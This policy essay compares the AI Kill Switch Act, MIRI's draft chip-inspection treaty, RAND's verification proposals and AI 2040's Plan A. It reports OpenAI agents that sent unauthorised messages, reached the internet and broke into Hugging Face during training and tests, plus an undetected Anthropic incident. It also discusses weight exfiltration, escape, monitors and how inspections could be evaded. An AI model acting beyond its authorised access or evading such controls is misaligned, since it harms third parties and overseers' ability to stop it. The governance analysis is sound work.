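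Even a broader bill would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face. Homeland Security must know which company to give an order to, and until 20 July nobody knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. By then OpenAI was already stopping the tests. The government's power would matter most if a company knew that its system was dangerous and refused to turn it off, or took too long to decide.

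The reporting duty might have done more. The agents' first unauthorised messages and internet access came during training in May, and the bill exempts testing but not training. If the duty had been in force and had covered unreleased models, OpenAI would have had 15 days from late May to report what its team had seen, so CISA would have heard by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. This assumes that one team's knowledge counts as the company's, and that someone at CISA would have understood what the report meant, which OpenAI's own managers did not.

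The bill does not require companies to monitor their AI systems. OpenAI had no working alarm on the July tests, and Anthropic did not find its April incident until it searched old records. Both would have complied with the bill by keeping an off switch, even though they had no reason to use it while the incidents went undetected. Requiring companies to monitor powerful agents continuously, in tests as well as in products, would address this weakness more directly than an emergency order.

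Congress has good reason to keep some exemption for tests. Testers try to get models to resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and companies might test less if each success counted as a covered incident. An amendment could exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Under that rule, the exemption would have ended when the agents first reached the internet, but a company could still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed sandbox without notifying Homeland Security.

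### The sponsors and their critics

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so someone must be able to stop them quickly. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), he calls for the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down a rogue model. Moran does not want to halt the technology, and says in the same piece that AI will keep advancing, "and it should". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the targets as systems that can cause catastrophic harm, although the bill's triggers are wider than that. Primetel's *Lawmakers propose federal AI kill switch* lists supporters including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, the group that opposed a national ban on data centres.

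The events of the summer give the sponsors a better argument than the one they made at the time. Two leading companies missed serious incidents for days or months, and one of them set the limits of the outside inquiry into its failure. OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A company that wants to pause has less to fear from competitors if the law can make them pause too.

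Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a mandatory kill switch would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the July agents did what OpenAI had directed them to do and found security flaws along the way. He considers the government very unlikely to be able to use such a power fast enough to stop a similar intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a target and stop competing on safety.

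The July dates support Thierer's point about speed. His description of the agents is less convincing, because OpenAI directed them to attack practice targets, not another company. His worry about a false sense of safety is reasonable, but without a legal minimum, competition had not persuaded either OpenAI or Anthropic to monitor its tests properly. A standard that gets stricter each year would reduce the problem, and the bill requires the department to review its rules annually.

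Critics also fear that officials would misuse the power. The bill defines losing control so broadly that a secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident that qualified, and the company would have to obey the order while it appealed. The duty to consult two other senior officials is a weak safeguard if all three answer to the same president. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. A stronger safeguard would be for each order to expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

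A shutdown would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model for their daily work. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent test results, shutting the model down could delay treatment. The bill would require the department to consider backup systems, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. But an earlier version trained in the same way may have the same fault, which would make it an unsafe replacement.

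Finally, an order to the developer would not stop copies of a model running on servers the developer does not control. The bill lets the department act as soon as a system gains unauthorised access to its own weights, which could prevent such copies if the access were noticed in time. Some proposals would build shutdown functions into chips, so that an order could also stop copies on someone else's hardware.

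### The bill's prospects

As of late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January, which leaves very little time for it to get through both the House and the Senate.

The bill's chances in the House may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the chamber. On 18 November they elected Lieu as caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He would have to reintroduce the bill, and could then rewrite the testing exemption. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. That separate bill may have to compete with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill whose original version would stop states from adding certain safety duties of their own.

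## A treaty that would confine AI chips to monitored sites

A shutdown order from Washington would not bind a developer in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that tries to solve this problem by putting nearly all of the world's AI chips under international inspection. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

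The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the alignment problem. Its rules would depend on where a chip is and what it is doing, whereas US export law depends mostly on who the customer is.

### Limits on training and research

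The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in Biden's executive order. Some existing models exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because better algorithms will get more out of each operation.

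By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many are open-weight, so the treaty could not stop people from using them. It would instead ban training any model that predates the treaty for more than 10^23 further operations.

A developer would need permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not for a smaller one. It would have to submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and officials could demand copies of the model partway through or order a pause.

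Most current uses of AI would remain legal. Companies could keep running existing chatbots, and scientists could keep working on specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosis or drug discovery. Officials could exempt driverless cars, medical technology and safety tests from the training limits, even for training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The treaty would also restrict research, since developers could otherwise keep improving models through better algorithms while staying within the compute limits. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify each kind of restricted work as banned or allowed under monitoring. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned work.

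To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible. They concede that a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

### A council of two

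The governing council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. Below it, the Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two drafts set the same limits on training: 10^24 operations for banned training, 10^23 for further training of old models, and 10^22 for supervised training. They also set the same maximum size for an unmonitored group of chips, and differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

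| Question | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| How does it decide? | By consensus | Usually by majority |
| How does a developer get approval for supervised training? | Written consent from US and Chinese inspectors | Automatically after 30 days' silence, unless the agency extends its review |
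| Who sees the details of declared training? | The technical body and both governments | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Is research outside machine learning restricted? | Only if it could lead to superintelligence or undermine inspections | Yes |

The two-member council gives the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, a reason to join, because neither could be outvoted. But it weakens the challenge inspection, the treaty's main tool against cheating. If someone reports a secret data centre, the council can order an inspection, and the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The order requires consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country could treat the veto as suspicious and act on that, but it would not get to see inside the building. Under the 15-member version, a majority could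 order the inspection over the host's objection.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, is a problem for both drafts because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

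### Finding and moving the chips

The treaty would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by fast enough network links, or worked on the same job. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440, so the November export rule's limit of 12,000,000 is about 47 times as high.

Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register listing every chip's type, location and, where available, serial number. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are under their existing owners, but smaller clusters might have to move into them. The facilities would have to be open to physical inspection, for example by being within 12 hours of an international airport, a condition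 no data centre in orbit could meet.

Governments could order owners to report their chips, search sales records and electricity use, and question technicians who build data centres. Intelligence agencies would search for sites that other governments had failed to declare. Scher and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

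The treaty's 16-chip limit is well below the size of site that its drafters are confident governments could find. They chose it because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, and because few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They considered introducing the rule in stages, starting with sites that have more than 100,000 chips, but noted that this would give cheats more time to hide their remaining chips.

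Scher and colleagues want to track existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's stock they are. Tracking only new chips would be easier, since so few companies make them, and would soon cover most chips as new ones outnumber old ones.

Owners of registered chips would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them and get the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrapped and then hide them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but not to countries outside the treaty. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

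### An office with 24 H100s

Suppose a medical software company keeps three servers in its office, each containing eight H100s. The treaty would cover this office because its 24 H100s exceed the threshold of 16. Within 120 days, the company's government would have to register the servers and place them in a declared facility. That would probably mean moving them to a larger data centre, since inspectors could not visit every office in the country.

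The company could not avoid this by sending one server to a branch office, because the treaty forbids splitting a cluster to get below the limit. A competitor that had only ever owned two of the same servers could keep its 16 H100s in its office without an inspector.

In the monitored data centre, the company could run an existing model to answer doctors' questions for as long as it liked. It could also train that model on medical records, within limits. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work at half their rated speed for 8-bit operations. At that speed, 24 H100s take just under five days to perform 10^22 operations, so the company could run a four-day job without approval but would need the American and Chinese inspectors to approve a two-week one. After 49 days it would reach 10^23 operations and have to stop, unless it had a medical exemption. If it trained a new model from scratch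 instead, it would reach the 10^24 limit in about 16 months.

The competitor with 16 chips would have to follow the same training rules, and would pass 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. But nobody would be monitoring its chips, so officials would depend on the company or one of its employees to report the run.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at declared facilities would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

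They could also slow the connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables would allow a data centre to run a chatbot but not to train one. Slow cables would limit reinforcement learning less, because a developer could probably run the model's attempts at tasks on slowly connected chips and save its fast connections for updating the weights.

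*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how two distrustful governments could check each other's AI data centres. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work, at known or hidden sites. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle detect violations if the others failed.

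Security features inside the chips could record which programs they ran. This would reveal more than any other method, but only if the American and Chinese governments both trusted the chips' manufacturer. Each would have reason to fear that a chip made in the other's country had a hidden flaw that let the owner falsify the record. Many existing chips may be too insecure for this and need to be replaced.

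Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the job the operator declared. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. No one has yet developed a reliable way to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, so an operator might be able to hide a second one.

Power meters and similar sensors could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done. If a data centre's declared jobs accounted for only 70 per cent of the electricity its chips used, inspectors would want to know what used the rest. An operator could try to explain the gap by understating how efficient its declared jobs were. Inspectors would therefore rerun parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides trusted, though a clever operator might design code or data to pass the test.

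Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These programmes fail when a secret project has few staff and all of them are loyal or afraid. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies, but some people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent. Their spies and intercepted messages may reveal a site inspectors don't know about, which a power meter in a declared building cannot do. But other countries may be unable to check the evidence, and an agency may refuse to publish it for fear of exposing a source.

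Baker and colleagues conclude that all six layers could eventually work together, but that operators could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand covert tampering by a state, so they want inspectors on site in the meantime.

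The six layers were also meant for much larger operations than the treaty covers. Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A permanent inspection team is reasonable for a data centre with 20,000 H100s but excessive for an office with 24. Moving small clusters into large buildings would reduce the number of sites to watch, but it would not help inspectors find owners who had not declared their clusters.

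### What the treaty would do about AI that already exists

The 16-chip limit would restrict where AI runs as well as where people train it. A copy of a frontier model probably needs more than 16 chips, so the largest models could lawfully run only at monitored sites. An agent that escaped from one of those sites would have trouble finding enough unmonitored chips in one place. No current US law confines AI systems so tightly. A smaller or compressed model could still run unmonitored on 16 H100s in an ordinary office.

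The treaty would place few limits on what existing models do inside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues say verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter much. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the models behind those agents had existed before the treaty, its training limits would not have prevented the attack, and inspectors looking for banned training might not have recognised it.

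Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments will have to control inference too, with more intrusive monitoring. A treaty negotiated now would probably need such controls from the start, but the draft contains few.

### Consent, secrecy and force

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, because governments do not tolerate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from anything else. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A sceptical government could reply that most of the researchers gave a lower figure.

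The treaty would also end America's lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the lead may not be worth much. They suggest starting with less burdensome steps, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as support grows. They think it would be a mistake to wait for clear evidence of danger, because by then someone may have trained a dangerous model, and there would be more chips to find.

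Companies would object to the intrusion. An American developer would have to show its training code to a Chinese inspector, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data from the building and allows lighter, more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. But inspectors could still remember useful ideas they saw. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

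They also concede that a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, citizens would live under the monitoring long before they faced the danger it is meant to prevent.

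A country might also sign the treaty and keep a secret data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the main limit of 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Even 1,000 chips, which they are not sure anyone could find, would pass it in 12 days. A country could therefore break the limit long before an intelligence agency noticed. This might not be serious at first, because the limit is deliberately set far below the largest current training runs, and the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26. That margin would shrink if secret research made training more efficient.

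Some critics might want a stricter treaty that destroyed the chips. A country that broke it would first have to build chip factories, which could take a decade or more, whereas under MIRI's draft it could seize the data centres on its own territory and start training. Scher and colleagues kept the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on other countries to respond quickly to a seizure.

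That response could include force. If sanctions and other pressure failed, or if there was no time to try them, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

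Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The article permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort and expect the threat alone to deter most violations, though it would deter a small country more than a nuclear power. The treaty also allows attacks on countries that never joined, which would have made no promise not to strike back.

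## AI 2040's Plan A: licensed data centres, industrial zones and a cap on robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and written by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. Its "Plan A" relies on inspections similar to those in MIRI's treaty, but it would let AI keep improving at a pace that the United States and China set together, while the treaty would hold AI close to its present level. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Plan A is its account of how governments could avoid both. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's position is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow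 it down until the world is ready.

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story rather than a draft law, and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group was still revising the text in late September, according to the Japanese company Timewell (2026). Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, contributed some of the writing. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the story's main device, which is that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The story's numbers are illustrative, and negotiators would have to settle the real ones.

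In the story, alarming advances in the late 2020s convince the US government that it has lost control of AI. The president fears that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone, so he proposes joint regulation. China agrees, partly because it has the same fears and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

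### Finding the chips

The two governments begin with the supply of new chips. The few companies that design or make advanced chips are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of those countries. Both governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander adds that buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell their chips.

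The governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The estimate comes from the group's own modelling of covert projects, and no government has tried such a search.

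The missing 1.5 per cent would be 225,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would together pass the 10^24 limit in MIRI's treaty in about 75 minutes, and reach 10^26 operations in five days. But to escape detection, a cheating government might have to spread them over 225 sites with 1,000 chips each, on Scher and colleagues' estimates, and training across so many sites is slow. The world's stock of chips would also have grown by the late 2020s, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be a larger number of chips.

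Plan A tolerates these hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government using them would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) and gain a decisive military advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose before then. Alexander gives two further reasons for a deadline. Arms-control agreements tend to break down; Russia suspended New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model without chip inspectors noticing.

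### Whitesites and a shared ceiling

The governments move the chips they have found into licensed data centres called whitesites, and each government may inspect the whitesites on the other's territory. Monitoring equipment, similar to the taps and reruns that RAND's researchers describe, shows what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. If it takes five, as tamper-resistant chips might, inspectors would rely on cruder checks in the first years of the deal, when each side would have the most reason to suspect the other.

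Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train models and sell access to them. A data centre that trains AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it is running the code it claims to run. Companies must also publish their research so that others can catch up.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, governments first declare their compute, then pause training, and later resume it under joint rules with published algorithms. The pause lasts a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. In the early 2030s training speeds up again under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise by the same amount at the same time.

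Alexander also describes the ceiling as a limit on compute. The two descriptions are compatible if every company has the same algorithms, because companies with equal compute should then produce roughly equal models. Shared algorithms would also fix a weakness of today's FLOP thresholds, which are the same for efficient and inefficient developers. Regulators would still have to lower the compute limit each time someone published a better algorithm, or capabilities would rise without anyone agreeing to it.

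In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capability when it reaches about the level of the most gifted humans. Very large numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment for several years. The AI Futures Project chose this level because it thinks guards, monitoring and secure buildings could contain such systems even if their goals were wrong. It does not think the same measures would contain a superintelligence.

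### Chips that either country could halt

Every chip in a licensed data centre would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop its work at any time. Alexander concedes that this software might not be ready when the deal begins. Until it is, data centres would have cruder kill switches or some other feature that makes them easy to stop.

A chip could enforce such a control by working only while it holds a recent permission signed by both governments. If either stopped signing, the chip would halt when its last permission ran out. Sastry and colleagues discussed shared consent for dangerous training runs, and Plan A would extend it to all the work in a data centre.

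Plan A would give a rival government an off switch, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the developer would keep the switch and the US government could only order the developer to act. Plan A's switch would also work on a copy that had escaped to another licensed data centre, but not on one running on the hidden 1.5 per cent.

AI 2040 calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine under which each side can destroy the other even if attacked first. If American inspectors found that a Chinese company had trained a model above the ceiling, the United States could halt Chinese data centres, and China would probably halt American ones in return. Since both governments expect this, neither gains much by breaking the rules.

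The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because halting a chip kills nobody directly and the owner can start it again. That makes the threat more believable but also more tempting to use for other purposes, such as halting a rival's data centres for a day in a dispute over tariffs. By the mid-2030s, when AI does much of the world's office work, a day's halt could be very expensive, and the country that depended more on AI would lose more. Anyone who stole or disabled a government's signing keys might also be able to stop a large part of the world's AI.

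### Keeping the weights inside

Whitesites would also limit how fast data can leave. According to Alexander, sending a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights fill 10 terabytes (8 × 10^13 bits) and the designers want a theft to take at least 20 years. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so the connection may carry at most about 127 kilobits a second. A 100-megabit home connection is nearly 800 times as fast.

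A data centre limited to 127 kilobits a second could send out roughly 2,600 English words a second, enough to serve about 65 users at once if each received 40 words a second. A commercial service with millions of users would need far more capacity. If the service had 1,000 such connections, an AI system that controlled all of them could send out its weights in about a week. Operators would therefore have to check that the outgoing data consisted of answers to users, as well as limit its speed. A service that generated video would be harder to fit under any such limit, because video takes up far more data than text.

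The safe speed also depends on the size of the model. At 127 kilobits a second, someone could copy out the weights of a 500-gigabyte model in a year. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its models from theft.

A model can cause harm over a slow connection without leaving the data centre. The code for breaking into a server may be only a few kilobytes, which the example connection would transmit in less than a second. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without needing to copy their weights anywhere. So Plan A would also have AI systems from other companies and countries watch every action and refer anything suspicious to humans, while testers keep attacking the data centre's defences. If an AI system escaped, officials would be ready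 to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy, which resembles Salib and Goldstein's argument for letting AI systems make contracts.

### Industrial zones

Plan A would let people anywhere use AI through a whitesite, but would restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which the participating countries would monitor much as they monitor the data centres. A hospital in any city could presumably ask a model about a diagnosis, while an automated factory designed and run by AI would have to be in a zone.

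One purpose is to prevent an economic arms race. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10), and could support an overwhelming army. The other purpose is to stop people misusing new technology. Equipment that makes a cancer treatment might also make a biological weapon or mirror life. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, and other living things might have little defence against them. Alexander adds that the zones would keep enormous automated factories away from people's homes.

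Inspectors would work in the zones, where AI acts on the physical world, as well as in the data centres where it runs. The zones would be much harder to inspect than the data centres. A data centre contains many copies of a few kinds of machine, but a zone might contain thousands of different factories, whose owners would all have trade secrets to protect from foreign inspectors.

### A cap on robots

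The scenario also limits how many robots and chips each country may have, through tradable permits. A government would issue a fixed number and let companies buy and sell them, as some governments do with permits to emit carbon dioxide. In 2032 the United States cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

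The scenario lets robot production grow by at most a factor of four each year, which suggests that the cap applies to yearly output. But a country that "has a cap" of 80 million robots might instead be allowed that many in total. The difference is fairly small, because most robots are new when growth is this fast. The growth rate matters much more. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave a limit of one doubling a year, though he may have meant the economy as a whole. The table shows two years of growth under each reading, assuming that no robot wears out. For caps on output, it leaves out robots made before 2032.

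| What the cap limits | Growth each year | Robots in 2032 | Robots in 2033 | Robots in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in existence | Fourfold | 80 million | 320 million | 1.28 billion |
| Yearly output | Fourfold | 80 million | 400 million | 1.68 billion |
| Total in existence | Twofold | 80 million | 160 million | 320 million |
| Yearly output | Twofold | 80 million | 240 million | 560 million |

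With fourfold growth, the United States would have about one robot per person in 2033 and at least four times as many the year after. With twofold growth, it would reach one per person in 2034 at the earliest if the cap covers the total.

These caps would not restrict anyone today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Growing from 500,000 to 80 million a year would take about 22 years at the average rate, but less than four if production quadrupled every year, as it does in the scenario. The cap would matter only if AI made factories far better at building more factories.

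The limit on chips is just as far from present conditions. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 300 times the world's stock in January 2026. At the efficiency of 2026 hardware, they would need over 3,000 gigawatts, about seven times what large users had asked to draw from the Texas grid. Future chips will need less power for the same work, but Plan A would still allow a great deal of growth, even though it is presented as a slowdown.

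A permit price can direct scarce robots to their most valuable uses. If a permit cost $200,000, a robot that earned its owner $50,000 a year would take four years to pay for it, while one that earned $400,000 a year would take six months. All 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion at that price, more than half of what the US economy produced in 2025. Existing manufacturers would receive most of that value if the government gave permits away, but the government could instead auction them and use the money for the yearly payment to citizens that Plan A proposes once AI can do most office jobs.

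Dividing the permits between countries would be harder. Allocating them by population would give China about four times as many as the United States. Basing the shares on the number of robots each country already has would favour China too, because its factories use more. The negotiators would also have to define a robot. If the definition covered driverless cars and small drones, much of the quota would go to machines that cannot build anything. Companies would get around a definition limited to humanoids by putting the same motors and software on wheels.

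### Who would govern it

The United States and China would set the ceiling and share control of the chip supply. Alexander says Congress should be involved on the American side, not only the president. Other countries would follow the same rules, with a status somewhere between voting member and observer. In return they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produced.

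Under Plan A, private companies would still develop the models. A commenter on the announcement doubted that this would last. The commenter argued that a government would take over the companies if it believed superintelligence was near and as dangerous as Plan A describes, and that American law already offers ways to do so. In one ending of the same group's AI 2027, a merger between companies and the state produces a dictatorship. Plan A tries to guard against this danger by spreading AI among enough companies and countries that seizing one company would not give a government control of the technology.

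The arrangement would end around 2040 with governments giving AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, once researchers were very certain that the systems were aligned. Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI system could refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup. AI 2040 proposes this because treaties fail when people break them. But if the researchers were wrong about alignment, people might be unable to take back control.

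### Would it create a surveillance state?

Many critics of Plan A said that tracking every advanced chip would require a "global panopticon". Alexander answers by comparing AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. American factories that make these medicines register with the government and accept inspections, pharmacies must show that they are secure, and a database records each sale. These rules annoy doctors and patients but have not created a police state, and there are far fewer chip factories than drug factories. He expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year.

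He also points out that chip companies already follow similar rules. When the Trump administration allowed some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required chipmakers to check their customers' customers and have an outside laboratory test the chips, and few people objected. Plan A would protect privacy better than present practice in one respect, because it calls for consumer AI services to stop retaining users' data.

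Ordinary computers would at first stay outside the rules. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might cap it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

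Alexander's reply is convincing about the chip rules, but those rules are the least intrusive part of Plan A. The comparison with medicines does not cover industrial zones under foreign inspection, limits on how many robots a country may build, or off switches controlled by a rival state. Even the chip rules will stay mild only if the plan finishes on time. Alexander writes that completely stopping the progress of chips and algorithms could require measures that seem authoritarian. If alignment research took 50 years instead of ten, governments would have to choose between those measures and letting the controls fail.

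### The end of new open-weight models

Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Old ones would remain legal, and nobody would search private computers for them. The ban follows from the rest of the plan, because monitored buildings and remote off switches can't control a model that anyone can download.

Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but doubts it would be large. Leading open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost rises to $10 billion by 2030, few companies will give the models away. Governments may also ban such models sooner because of their hacking abilities, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

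Plan A proposes open algorithms as a substitute for open weights. A company would keep its weights private but publish the research behind them, so that any other company with as much compute could build a comparable model. If one government censored its country's models, people could use models from another country. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

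A student or small business that now runs a model privately would gain little from published research, which is useful only to someone who can afford a training run. Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, and that the United States could pressure foreign companies into blocking American users. Operators of hidden data centres could read the published research too, which is partly why MIRI's treaty would forbid publishing it. The estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade has to account for this help.

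### Two governments and everyone else

Plan A would spread AI models widely but leave the most important decisions to the United States and China. A company in Brazil could have a data centre and the world's best algorithms, but the American or Chinese government could still stop its chips. Brazil would have no equivalent power over American or Chinese chips.

Alexander answers that the present race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in a single company and its government. He argues that other countries can do little about advanced AI now, and that under Plan A they would at least receive compute and income. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one against a different agreement, such as one that required a third party's signature before either of the two governments could halt chips in another country. AI 2040 opposes letting any single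 government censor AI, but a switch that either of two governments can use would give each of them that power.

### Officials who ignore the evidence

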